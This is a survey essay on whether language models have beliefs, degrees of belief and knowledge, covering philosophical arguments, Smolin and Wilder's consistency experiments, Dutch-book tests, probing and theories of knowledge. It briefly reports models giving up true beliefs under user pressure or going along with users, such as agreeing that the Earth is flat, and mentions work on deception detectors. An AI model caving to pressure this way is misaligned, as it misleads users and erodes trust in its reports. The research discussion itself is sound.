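Emily Bender and Alexander Koller extend the worry about contact with a thought experiment. A very intelligent octopus taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. One islander then invents a catapult and describes it. Bender and Koller doubt that the octopus could understand the description, since it has never seen anything on land. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that contact can be indirect. Cats cause people to write about cats, and what people write shapes the network. Similarly, a barometer has no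 direct contact with a coming storm, but its reading carries information about the storm because falling air pressure affects the barometer and brings the storm. Their reply shows that a system can represent things without direct contact with them, but not that it has beliefs about them, since barometers have no beliefs.

Shanahan left open whether systems that contain language models could have beliefs. He thought that talk of belief would be less problematic for a system that made guesses about a picture, checked them, perhaps by asking a person, and then adjusted its network to avoid repeating its mistakes. Many present systems come closer to this condition than BOT did. A coding agent writes a program, tests it and changes its plan when a test fails. The agent did not make up the evidence from the failed test and cannot change it by what it says. By Shanahan's standard, the agent has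 a better claim to beliefs about its program than BOT has to beliefs about Burundi.

He would still urge caution, because people learn language from one another in a world they share, and they have a common evolutionary history. This shared background explains why we naturally ascribe beliefs to each other, but it can hardly be a requirement for having beliefs. Shevlin imagines aliens with cities and art but without hunger, pain or any emotion like ours. We would struggle to explain anything they did without supposing that they believed and wanted things.

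Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if its owner ought to revise it in the face of strong counter-evidence. Since nobody ought to do what they cannot do, the owner must also be able to revise it. A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so it may seem unable to revise anything. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that it can revise its view within a conversation, as ChatGPT does when a user corrects it about Evans and McDowell. This reply applies to the instance in that conversation but not to the trained model, because the same weights may produce the same mistake in the next conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that models might therefore have beliefs while they are responding, and only unchanging stored representations the rest of the time.

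### From answers to beliefs

Cappelen and Dever think most of this theory comes too early. They start from what anyone can observe. When we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They then argue that whatever reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and that whatever knows something also believes it. They add that answering is an action, that actions involve intentions, and that intentions involve goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and plans.

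Cappelen and Dever say that answering questions is strong evidence of belief, not that believing consists in it, so they don't think imaginary machines that talk well but have no mind count against their view. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that Jones is the murderer, and the mere possibility of an innocent explanation doesn't make us less confident. They also consider someone who accepts that Claude has answered a question about the capital of Spain but denies that it knows the answer. They reply that teachers infer knowledge from correct answers all the time, so anyone who refuses to do the same for Claude needs to give a reason.

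Schwitzgebel and Pober's mimicry argument gives a reason to doubt that fluent text shows belief. If Jones is standing on a film set, the knife and the corpse tell us very little, because the scene would look the same whether or not anyone had died. Fluent text from a system trained to imitate text is weak evidence for the same reason. The defender has to point to something that copying would not explain, which can't be found by glancing at a conversation.

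The word "answer" is also ambiguous. A calculator answers when we type in 7 × 8, but nobody infers that it knows arithmetic. If ChatGPT answers questions only in this sense, its answers don't show that it knows anything. If answering requires understanding the question, then it plausibly does imply knowledge, but the sceptic will deny the argument's premise that ChatGPT answers questions. Cappelen and Dever anticipate this and argue that people who say ChatGPT answers them are neither speaking loosely nor pretending. They may be right about what people mean, but those people could still be mistaken about what ChatGPT does.

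### Less demanding kinds of belief

Grzankowski and colleagues are more cautious. They think that when something behaves as if it had a mind, we should by default ascribe mental states to it, and withdraw the ascription if we find a good reason to. They apply this default only to mental states that are undemanding according to some plausible theory. Belief qualifies because, on a lean version of Fodor's theory, it is just an inner state that represents something and has the usual effects of a belief. They call this F-belief. Conscious experience does not qualify, and they advise much more caution about ascribing it.

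They treat the fact that ordinary people readily say models believe things as evidence about what the word "belief" covers. Biologists similarly use everyday talk about plants to help them identify a group that includes all green plants, even though that group excludes kelp, which most people would have called a plant.

An obvious objection is that this makes the conclusion trivial, since it is no surprise that models might have beliefs if "belief" is simply redefined as F-belief. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that F-belief is a real mental kind, leaner than human belief, and that finding it in a model would be a discovery. The reply is fair, but it makes the ascription harder to justify. On Fodor's theory, behaviour is only a sign of the inner state, so a model's fluent conversation can justify at most a provisional ascription. A firmer one requires finding the state and showing that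 it has the right effects.

Shevlin, one of these authors, has since suggested that we stop treating belief as all or nothing. He proposes that language models may be minimal cognitive agents, with beliefs and desires but perhaps few other mental states. Their states can be more or less belief-like in several respects, including how well they respond to evidence, how freely they combine with others in reasoning, and how much feeling goes with them. Human beliefs already differ in these ways. A religious conviction may last a lifetime and matter deeply, while a belief about where one's glasses are comes and goes. People with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but many never work out who did it or why. A language model's states cover almost every subject and combine easily, but many vanish at the end of a conversation, and nothing suggests that the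 model minds losing them.

He also argues against the view that models only play characters with beliefs. We can predict what a character on stage will do because an actor with real beliefs and intentions is playing the part. If a model can keep up the part of a helpful assistant while it takes in new information and works with others, something must be doing what the actor does.

Critics of such liberal views usually bring up the chess computer. We can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win and believes its queen is in danger, so it seems that it must have beliefs too. Shevlin answers that the computer's states concern only the game and play no part in reasoning about anything else, and that grouping them with human beliefs would explain very little. A graded view can accommodate this example but has more difficulty with comparisons. A model may be better than a dog at drawing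 conclusions and worse at retaining what it has learned, and there is no single scale for ranking them as believers. We may have to settle for describing what each does well and badly. Shevlin also sets aside the question of whether a model's states represent anything at all, and he accepts that his case is incomplete without an answer. If they represent nothing, they are not beliefs about Austin or anything else, however much they resemble beliefs in other ways.

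### Representing the world and acting on it

Goldstein and Levinstein take up that question and, in the version of their paper published in 2026, reach different conclusions about representation and action. They find strong evidence that language models represent the world. The models' inner states carry information about things outside them, affect what the models produce, and in some cases have a structure that matches what they represent. For example, in the network that learned Othello from lists of moves, a probe could read the contents of each square with an error rate of 1.7%.

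A map represents a city without believing anything about it, so representation is not enough for belief. Nearly every theory also requires beliefs to guide action, and the evidence that chatbots meet this requirement is suggestive but inconclusive. Chatbots act mainly by producing text, but this is no great obstacle, since a person who could only send messages would still have beliefs and could still pursue goals. In one set of experiments, versions of ChatGPT played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. The GPT-3 version made more generous proposals after playing the second role. Coding agents provide better evidence, since they break a task into parts, follow a plan over many steps and revise it when something goes wrong. An interpretationist would naturally describe them as having beliefs about the code and wanting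 to finish the job.

Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons to hesitate. The user sets the agent's goals, many agents start each session with no memory of the last, and an agent's behaviour may reflect a mix of training and instructions with no settled order of priorities. The point about goals seems weak, because employees also take their goals from others. The lack of settled priorities is a more serious problem, because interpretationists identify beliefs by looking for goals that an agent pursues consistently.

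They think instability may be the most serious threat. A small change in the wording of a prompt can make a model behave quite differently, which makes it hard to say what the model believes or wants. Instability is also a problem for representationalists, because a state that guides behaviour under one wording but not another may not function as a belief.

They suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, so an instance playing chess and an instance writing poetry need not agree. Or a model might have steady beliefs and a steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say what it does not believe. But if every new prompt creates a new believer, contradictions between conversations can no longer count against the claim that models have beliefs. And if models often say what they do not believe, their answers become poor evidence of their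 beliefs. Either reply therefore needs support from something steadier than the answers, such as consistent choices within one conversation or a state in the network that stays the same when the wording changes.

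## Whether one belief lies behind a model's many answers and decisions

People who believe something usually show it in more than one way. A doctor who thinks a patient probably has kidney disease will say so, order a test and decline to bet that the patient is healthy. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) investigated whether a single degree of belief could likewise account for all of a language model's answers and decisions about the same case.

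One of their cases is a 70-year-old man who reports no high blood pressure, diabetes or heart disease. A model might have to estimate the probability that he has chronic kidney disease, decide whether to screen him, or advise on a bet that pays out if he has it. If its responses are unrelated to each other, there is little point in saying that it believes anything about him.

### Sixteen outputs and one hidden number

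Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the models judged patients from an American health survey. In the second, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which most players try to identify the werewolves hidden among them. In one game, the model sees only what a player called Alex can see. Two of the six other survivors are werewolves, so without other evidence, the chance that one of them, Jamie, is a werewolf is one in three. In the third domain, the models predicted which of two groups in a social-science experiment would have the higher average result. For example, people who have just read about rising share prices might give a higher rating of how well blue-collar workers are doing than people who have read about phone networks.

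Each model produced 16 outputs per case. Three were judgements of probability: a number, a choice among five ranges, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were decisions between two options. Every prompt included an instruction to reason before answering.

Smolin and Wilder then supposed that one hidden number, z, lies behind all 16 outputs for a case. It runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease, that Jamie is a werewolf, or that the first group will have the higher result. The probability that the model states should equal z on average, with some random variation. For a decision, the formula is:

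logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z), with β greater than 0

The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Each prompt has its own α and β, which stay the same for every case. Together they set a threshold, the value of z at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. With a larger β, the model switches more sharply from no to yes as z passes the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20% and z is one third. The model then says yes 67% of the time if β is 1, and 94% of the time if β is 4.

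The formula has to be restrictive, because a single number can reproduce any behaviour if we can link the two however we like. Suppose a model makes its 13 decisions by tossing a coin. We could write its answers as digits, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and call 0.1011001110100 its degree of belief. If the rule for each decision were to say yes when the corresponding digit is 1, this number would fit every answer but contain no information about kidneys. Smolin and Wilder rule this out by requiring β to be positive, so that a higher degree of belief always makes yes more likely. They also assume that the outputs vary independently once z is fixed. Any correlation among the 16 outputs must therefore come from z, so z plays the role of Whiten's intervening variable.

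They estimated the constants from one set of cases and made predictions about others. For each new patient, they inferred z from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions, or inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgements. They scored the predictions with a concordance index. For the screening decision, they took every pair of patients in which the model screened only one, and the index is the fraction of those pairs in which the screened patient had the higher prediction. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

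Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in their outputs. Less capable models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement. If one attitude had guided what the models said and another what they decided, a second number should have helped.

In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other outputs combined. A capable model's estimate of how likely something is predicts its decisions well, although a bare "I believe" may carry little information.

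Smolin and Wilder also applied a condition from Yamin and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. If a model's decisions rest on z, then once we know z, also knowing the decisions should not help us predict who is ill. If a model had the same z for two groups of patients but screened mainly the group that turned out to have the disease, it would be deciding with information that its supposed belief left out. In highly capable models, this leftover information was small on average, below 5% on a relative measure.

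### Three versions of one decision

Twelve of the 13 decisions came in matched sets of three. One version gave a threshold, such as "screen if the probability is at least 33.3%". Another offered a bet that wins r points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not. The third specified that missing a case is r times as bad as a false alarm.

If p is the probability of disease, the bet gains p × r − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is greater than 1 ÷ (r + 1). When r = 2, this threshold is one third. The version with costs has the same threshold, because screening has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) is less than p × r.

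| Version | If the probability is 40% | If the probability is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Screen at 33.3% or more | Above the threshold, so screen | Below the threshold, so do not screen |
| Win 2 points or lose 1 | 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 = +0.2, so accept | 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 = −0.1, so decline |
| A miss costs 2, a false alarm 1 | Screening costs 0.6 on average and not screening 0.8, so screen | Screening costs 0.7 on average and not screening 0.6, so do not screen |

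The researchers also set r to 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%. If a model had a steady degree of belief, followed its instructions and judged options only by their average result, it would make the same choice in all three versions.

GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models in the study, came close to this. Weaker models had different thresholds for different versions, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same decision in another form.

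Reluctance to bet does not show that a belief is missing, since many people who are sure a coin is fair would still refuse to bet on it at good odds. Smolin and Wilder suggest that it is useful to describe even weaker models as having degrees of belief, though not necessarily probabilities. These models' decisions do rise with z, but the same z can lead to different choices when the wording changes. Smolin and Wilder's suggestion seems generous to the weakest models, whose decisions depended only loosely on z.

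So far, the researchers had always seen how a model responded to the same prompt in other cases. In a harder test, they used one formula for all three versions:

logit P(yes) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(t)]

Here t is the threshold that the prompt implies, and α and β no longer depend on the version. The researchers fitted the formula to two versions and predicted the third, then did the same with domains, and then did both at once. For example, constants fitted to kidney screening and Werewolf were used to predict which social-science experiments a model would choose to run. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked the choices almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. They were much less accurate for weaker models. If a model had unrelated habits for patients and games, its choices in one domain would not be so predictable from its choices in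 others.

### Whether a rule could pass

A spreadsheet could pass this test by adding up points for age, blood pressure and diabetes, turning the total into a probability and comparing that with the threshold in the prompt. Its outputs would fit a single z perfectly. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. They set out to measure how useful it is to describe a model as having beliefs, which matters most to interpretationists.

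The spreadsheet is an odd example for a sceptic to choose, however, because it has one inner quantity that depends on many facts and controls many decisions. Critics of animal mindreading usually proposed rules without such a quantity. The equivalent here would be a separate rule for each prompt, such as "screen anyone over 60" and "accept the bet if the patient has diabetes". Older patients are more likely to have diabetes, so these rules would often agree, and a single z would predict the outputs fairly well. High concordance therefore does not exclude separate rules. But to explain the other results, the sceptic would need some reason to expect separate rules to agree on nearly the same threshold in three different wordings, and for patients, werewolves and experiments.

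A model might also write down a probability while reasoning and then apply the instruction to it. For example, it might estimate about 12% and decide to screen because that is more than 10%. The prompts encourage this by asking for reasoning first. Simple arithmetic could then explain much of the agreement between the decisions, but not why a model arrives at similar probabilities when it works through the same case again for a different prompt. Whatever produces those similar estimates is the best candidate for a belief.

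The test also doesn't show whose belief it is. A model playing a cautious doctor could give 16 consistent answers from the doctor's point of view, and z would then describe the character.

### Beliefs of models and beliefs of instances

If degrees of belief were fixed in the weights, every conversation about the same patient should produce about the same estimate. Smolin and Wilder tested this with two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, on 30 cases from each domain. They had each model reason about each case five times without telling it to settle on a number. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times with a request for a probability, which gave 25 estimates per case.

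Some of the variation in these estimates comes from differences between the pieces of reasoning, and some remains among answers that follow the same piece. The share that depends on the reasoning is:

B ÷ (B + W)

B is the variance between the pieces of reasoning and W is the variance within them. If both standard deviations are five percentage points, B and W are both 25 and the share is a half. The measured shares were typically about a half. Two instances with the same weights and the same facts about a patient can therefore reach different views because of what each has already written. The exact figure may not hold more widely, because it comes from only two models, neither of them among the strongest.

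In a second version, the researchers followed each piece of reasoning with all 16 prompts. Outputs that followed the same piece usually predicted one another better than outputs that followed different pieces, sometimes much better, but outputs from different pieces still predicted one another to some extent. In these experiments, a degree of belief therefore belonged partly to the trained model and partly to the instance.

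This is close to the experiment Sober proposed for chimpanzees, in which researchers hold the cue fixed and check whether two responses still vary together. Here the patient stayed the same and the responses did vary together, but the model could read its own earlier reasoning before each answer. A sceptic can say that this text was the cue and that 16 separate rules responded to it.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a larger difference between asking questions in one conversation and asking them in several. They used Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who accepts them. For example, a model might give a 60% probability that a film will get a review score of at least 95% and a 50% probability that it won't. If it bet according to those probabilities, it would pay 1.10 for two bets that together return exactly 1. When the researchers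 asked three models related questions in separate conversations, they could usually construct such bets in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, they could do so in only 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one of 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

These results are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's, because a small inconsistency is enough for a Dutch book. A model with a steady z of 55% might give an outcome a probability of 60% in one conversation and give the opposite outcome 50%, instead of 45%, in another. Smolin and Wilder's formula treats such differences as noise.

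The improvement within a conversation is harder to interpret. Filbry and colleagues conclude that models can apply the rules of probability but lack a lasting, shared representation that would keep their answers consistent across conversations. Within one conversation, a model can use its earlier answers to make the next one fit. That instance of the model may be forming a belief and keeping to it, or it may only be checking its arithmetic.

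### Confidence and action

Other experiments have found models acting against their stated confidence. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, all now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They began with a betting market that put a fair coin's chance of heads at 25%. Nearly all the models correctly bet on heads, so they understood the task.

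The researchers then used real questions about future events. They measured a model's confidence, showed it the market's probability and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model with 60% confidence in an event should bet against it if the market's probability is 80%. No model bet on the right side more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models chose the wrong side more than half the time.

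A sensible forecaster might revise its estimate after seeing the market's figure, since other people may know something it doesn't. That would explain smaller bets, but not bets on the wrong side. A forecaster that moves from 60% towards the market's 80% is still below 80%, and should still bet against the event.

In another experiment, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. They searched more often when their confidence was low, but the connection was generally moderate, and close to zero for some models. In a third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models sometimes gave up answers they had been confident about and defended answers they had doubted. Telling the smaller models to stick to beliefs they were confident in made them somewhat more consistent.

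Pal and colleagues offer two explanations, and think both are probably partly true. Models may have no fixed confidence that guides their actions, or the researchers may have measured it badly. They measured it by asking the model, sampling repeated answers and reading the probabilities of its output tokens. The first two methods were about equally well calibrated, meaning that their confidence scores matched how often the answers were right to a similar degree. But repeated sampling agreed with the models' actions much better than asking did, scoring 0.61 against 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. So at least one of these methods must be a poor measure of whatever guides the models' actions.

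Later evidence is mixed. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering questions when wrong answers carried a heavy penalty, even when their own stated confidence implied that they should abstain. By contrast, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models decided roughly as they should given their own estimates of success, but that these estimates were too high. Such a model acts on a mistaken belief, and the mistake is no reason to deny that it has the belief. Smolin and Wilder's results also suggest that the gap between confidence and action shrinks as models become more capable. But they tested single decisions about written cases, where consistency is easier to maintain than in a long task with tools and an insistent user.

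In one game, a model's answers apparently had no fixed commitment behind them. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* describes a version of 20 questions in which a model had to choose a secret target and answer yes or no to a user's guesses. A person who has thought of a tiger can remember it without saying so, but the model's target shifted as the game went on. Its replies were sensible individually but did not all describe the same thing.

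### Responding to evidence

A degree of belief should also change by the right amount when new evidence arrives. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% chance of having a disease, and estimates that a positive test is three times as likely in someone who has the disease as in someone who doesn't. After a positive test, the odds should rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. If the model gives 70%, its new estimate conflicts with its earlier ones, whether or not the patient has the disease.

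Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) made comparisons of this type in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*. Some ways of having a model update on evidence matched Bayes' rule almost exactly, while others seemed to rely on a learned shortcut. The shortcut often gave better results on the task, and Chen and colleagues infer that the probabilities the models supplied described the world poorly. A doctor may likewise diagnose patients better from experience than by calculating from her guesses about how reliable each symptom is. In such cases, the inconsistency may show only that the stated figures misdescribe what the doctor or the model has learned.

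Filbry and colleagues found that models update on evidence much better when they reason before answering. They invented classes of proteins, so that no model could have memorised the facts, and gave models the exact probabilities linking each class to its attributes and those attributes to experimental results. The models had to use these to work out how likely each result was for each class. They updated badly when they answered immediately, but with reasoning, recent models came close to the exact answer, and Gemma 4 31B identified the right protein as well as an ideal Bayesian reasoner did. However, the task mainly tested calculation, because it supplied everything needed to compute the answer. Reasoning also helped a great deal in a guessing game about animals, where the models had to rely on their own judgements, and Gemma's updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. *Why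 Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that in longer strategic games, models' updates were roughly Bayesian at first but became less so over time.

### Beliefs under pressure

Some beliefs support so many others that people hardly ever give them up in an argument. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested whether models have anything similar. The study chose five facts, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4, and put eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 through conversations designed to make them give way. The user appealed to friendship and trust, or argued that a model which only learned patterns from text could not be certain of anything, but offered no evidence about the facts themselves.

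Every model eventually accepted the falsehood or suspended judgement in at least one case. GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat and described a sun circling above it like a lamp. Some newer models resisted appeals to friendship for much longer, but gave in to arguments about how little they could verify.

The researchers counted a model as having given way at a given turn if it did so in any of five runs. A model that gives way in one run out of ten will do so at least once in five runs about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). The method can show that a model is capable of giving way, but not how often it does. The researchers also did not test people in the same conversations. Sokol and colleagues conclude only that these facts did not work as core beliefs for these models under these conditions. A belief can be real without being a core belief, and someone who gives up a view under pressure did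 hold it before.

It is also unclear what changed when a model gave way. In Sokol and colleagues' transcripts, Gemini 3 Pro agreed that evolution was false, then refused to repeat it and said it had been trying to work within the user's framework. This looks more like going along with the user than changing its mind. In another conversation, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 a "friendly" persona and argued with it at length about the Moon landings. GPT-5.2 ended by offering a figure of 50% to represent withholding judgement, but that figure may reflect the argument more than the model's confidence.

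Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a model may be honest both times when it contradicts itself across contexts, because prompts sometimes seem to change what it believes. Researchers could therefore mistake a change of belief for a lie. They recommend varying the circumstances and watching how the model's actions change. For instance, after GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, a researcher could have asked it to plan the shortest flight from London to Tokyo. A route over the Arctic would suggest that it still relied on a round Earth.

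### Doubts about ascribing confidence

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who say a model is 75% confident usually mean it literally. They think it plausible that models have degrees of confidence, but consider the evidence inconclusive. They warn that even if models have them, the usual methods of measuring them may give false results.

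Pal and colleagues used three methods to estimate a model's confidence in a claim. We can ask a model how confident it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. We can ask who directed the film 100 times and count how often it says Fincher. Or we can ask it to judge the claim true or false and measure the probability it gives to the word "True". The three figures may disagree, and none of them is guaranteed to be the model's confidence.

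Smolin and Wilder's method partly answers this worry by treating each output as an imperfect measurement of z and checking it against the others. A bathroom scale that always agrees with fifteen other weighing devices is probably measuring weight. The check is weaker if all the devices share a fault, and the 16 outputs could share one because they are all text from the same network.

Their finding about instances raises a further difficulty for repeated sampling, because differences between instances can look like uncertainty in a single believer. Suppose half of a model's instances reason their way to a probability of 10% and the other half to 30%. The average is 20%, but no instance holds that view.

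Keeling and Street also distinguish two meanings of confidence. Economists often treat degrees of belief as a convenient summary of someone's choices, while psychologists usually mean a real inner state that helps to cause those choices. Smolin and Wilder have good evidence that capable models have degrees of belief in the economists' sense, at least for decisions like the ones they tested. Whether models have them in the psychologists' sense is still open, because a model could produce consistent estimates by imitating a well-calibrated person. Keeling and Street note that researchers already recognise this possibility.

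### Looking inside the network

To find an inner state, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a model's internal activity. They give the model many statements, some true and some false, and record its activity as a list of numbers, h, after each one. They then find a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, that best separate the true statements from the false ones:

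P(true) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The term w·h is the sum of each number in h multiplied by its matching weight. If h were (2, −1), w were (1, 0.5) and b were 0, the sum would be 1.5 and the probability about 0.82. Real networks have thousands of numbers at each layer. If the probe also works on new statements, the activity carries information that correlates with whether a statement is true.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes this way in 2023, on statements that people had labelled true or false. A year earlier, Collin Burns and colleagues had found a method that needs no labels. It looks for a direction in the network's activity along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores, such as 0.9 and 0.1, since exactly one of them should be true.

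The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested the two approaches on LLaMA 30B, an early open model, and report in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* that both failed in basic ways. Probes that did well on plain statements did badly when the statements contained "not". Anyone who understands that Paris is in France also understands that "Paris is not in France" is false. The probes were apparently detecting something that correlated with truth in the training examples but not elsewhere.

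The behaviour-rule objection also applies to the probe. A classifier trained on labelled statements may pick out statements that sound familiar rather than those that are true. The method without labels has a similar weakness, because a statement can differ from its negation in being widely accepted as well as in being true. Labels also create a conceptual problem. Researchers label statements by what is true, but they want to know what the model takes to be true, which is different when the model is mistaken.

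One safeguard is to train the same type of probe on arbitrary labels. If it does almost as well, its success on the real labels is due more to the probe than to the model. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) uses linear probes with controls to study belief-like representations.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein went on to propose four standards for calling an inner state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The state should generally match the truth on subjects the model can be expected to know about. It should be logically coherent, so that it does not mark both a statement and its negation as true. It should work the same way across subjects, instead of needing one probe for geography and another for medicine. And the model should use the state to produce its answers and decisions.

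A requirement of accuracy must allow for false beliefs. Without one, though, researchers could not tell a state that represents what the model takes to be true from one that represents the opposite, since both would be equally coherent. In the experiments on behaviour, Filbry and colleagues' Dutch books test coherence, and Smolin and Wilder's transfer from patients to werewolves resembles uniformity. Their method does not require accuracy, since a model could be wrong about every patient and still act on a single degree of belief.

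Internal evidence is most valuable for the standard of use. To test for use, researchers have to alter the state and check that the model's behaviour changes to match, as with Yetman's conditions for representation.

Internal evidence cannot replace behaviour. Friedman and Duede argued in 2026 that researchers need behaviour to interpret what they find inside a network. For example, researchers call a pattern of activity a belief that a patient is probably ill because it appears when the prompt describes certain symptoms and because changing it alters the model's answers and decisions. Without those effects, they would have no reason to call it a belief rather than a trace of the words in the prompt.

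Internal evidence is still useful alongside their argument, because sixteen separate rules and one shared state could produce the same outputs in every case tried so far but would respond differently to interference. Suppose researchers found a state that matched z for the 70-year-old man and raised it while leaving his description unchanged. If the model relied on that state throughout, its stated probability should rise, and it should become more willing to screen him and to accept the bet, by about the amounts that Smolin and Wilder's formula predicts. If only the stated probability rose, the state would help determine how the model talks about risk, but the decisions would depend on something else.

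## Whether reliable correct answers amount to knowledge

A model can hold a steady degree of belief about a patient and still be wrong. Knowledge requires being right, and not just by luck. Philosophers disagree about what else it requires, and the force of the behaviour-rule objection depends partly on who is right. If a simple rule produced the answer "Austin", that is usually a reason to doubt that the model knows it. But if the rule reliably gives the right answer, it might be what turns a true answer into knowledge.

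### Truth, belief and luck

Most accounts of knowledge require truth and belief. Nobody can know that Dallas is the capital of Texas, because it isn't, though models in the KaBLE tests rarely objected when a speaker claimed to know a falsehood. Truth and belief are not enough for knowledge, because a true belief can be a lucky one. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a model that says "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to any tracking data. If the package does arrive on Tuesday, the model was right but did not know that it would. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes four philosophers who deny that being right by luck is knowledge.

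One way to exclude luck is to require justification, meaning good reasons for the belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier argued that even a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) retells a well-known example. John sees what looks like a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep there. The animal is a dog, but a real sheep is standing where he can't see it. Similarly, a model can reach the right total because two mistakes in its written reasoning cancel out.

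Reliabilists hold that an account of knowledge has to mention the reliability of the process that produced the belief, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008). David Armstrong, according to the same encyclopedia, compared a belief that amounts to knowledge to the reading of a good thermometer. Given the laws of nature, the thermometer would not show that reading unless it were correct. On this view, the believer doesn't have to know why the process works.

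### Ants, rats and dogs

Robert Stalnaker has a broader account, on which knowledge is information one can use to guide one's actions. This fits the way we talk about animals. A desert ant that has wandered in search of food runs straight back to its nest, so we say it knows where the nest is. It finds its way by keeping a running total of its distances and turns. If someone moves it ten metres to one side, it runs the course it would have run anyway and misses the nest by about ten metres. The ant is plainly following a rule, but few people would conclude that an undisturbed ant doesn't know the way home, and the rule explains how it knows. Rats that have learned their way to the food in a maze and dogs that return to a buried bone may use richer methods, but they too have information that guides what they do.

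In *Knowledge as Natural Phenomenon* (2002), the philosopher Hilary Kornblith argues that scientists who study animal behaviour mean it literally when they say that animals know things. He takes this knowledge to be reliably produced true belief, and thinks it is what philosophers have been talking about all along. *A Pluralist Account of Knowledge as a Natural Kind* (Stephens 2016) sets out Kornblith's reasoning. Animals need to recognise things in their surroundings, such as food and predators, so evolution favours animals that can represent them. A single belief may explain why a rat turned left today, but to explain why rats keep finding food from one generation to the next, we have to add that their beliefs are usually true.

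On Kornblith's account, a simple rule can still defeat a claim to knowledge by making belief unnecessary to explain the behaviour. He asks whether explaining what an animal does requires mentioning information, or whether a lower-level explanation, perhaps a chemical one, is enough. Woodlice, for instance, move more in dry air and less in damp air, so they tend to end up in damp places without needing any belief about where the damp is. But if an animal does have a belief and the belief is true, the only remaining question is whether the process that produced it is reliable, and simple processes are often very reliable.

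Stephens reports that Martin Kusch and José Luis Bermúdez think Kornblith underrates the difference between people and other animals, because even unreflective human knowledge involves logical reasoning. Stephens himself objects that other sciences, such as cognitive neuroscience, also use the idea of knowledge to explain things, and do not all mean by it what Kornblith does. Language models are hard to place in this debate because they have the language that Bermúdez thinks such reasoning requires, but no biological needs for true beliefs to serve.

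### Paul's instrumental knowledge

The philosopher L. A. Paul proposed in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in January 2026 that language models have a kind of knowledge suited to what they are. She had developed the idea earlier with the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim.

1. People's ordinary knowledge, which Yildirim and Paul call worldly knowledge, draws on a model of the world, an inner picture of things and how they affect one another.
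2. Language models lack such a world model, so they don't know things in the way people do.
3. They do have an instrument, next-word prediction, which gives true answers on many subjects.
4. What a model gains by using this instrument is instrumental knowledge.
5. A model has such knowledge when it meets revised versions of three familiar conditions: truth, belief and reliability.

For a model to know the capital of Texas, the conditions might be that the answer "Austin" is true, that the model is in a state that, like a belief in a person, leads it to say "Austin" rather than "Houston", and that its predictions on questions of this kind are regularly right. An answer that came up only through a lucky draw among the possible next tokens would therefore not qualify.

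Others dispute the premise that language models lack world models. Lupyan and colleagues (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence*, argue that language contains abstractions built up over generations, and that a powerful enough system learns a compressed model of the world from it, including much of the world's causal structure. The network that learned Othello from lists of moves is a small example, since its inner states tracked the board. Yildirim and Paul themselves suggested in 2024 that models might acquire some worldly knowledge. If the premise is false, Paul's argument that models have instrumental knowledge still stands, but models may also have some of the knowledge she reserves for people.

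### A thermostat, a list, an encyclopedia and an inventor

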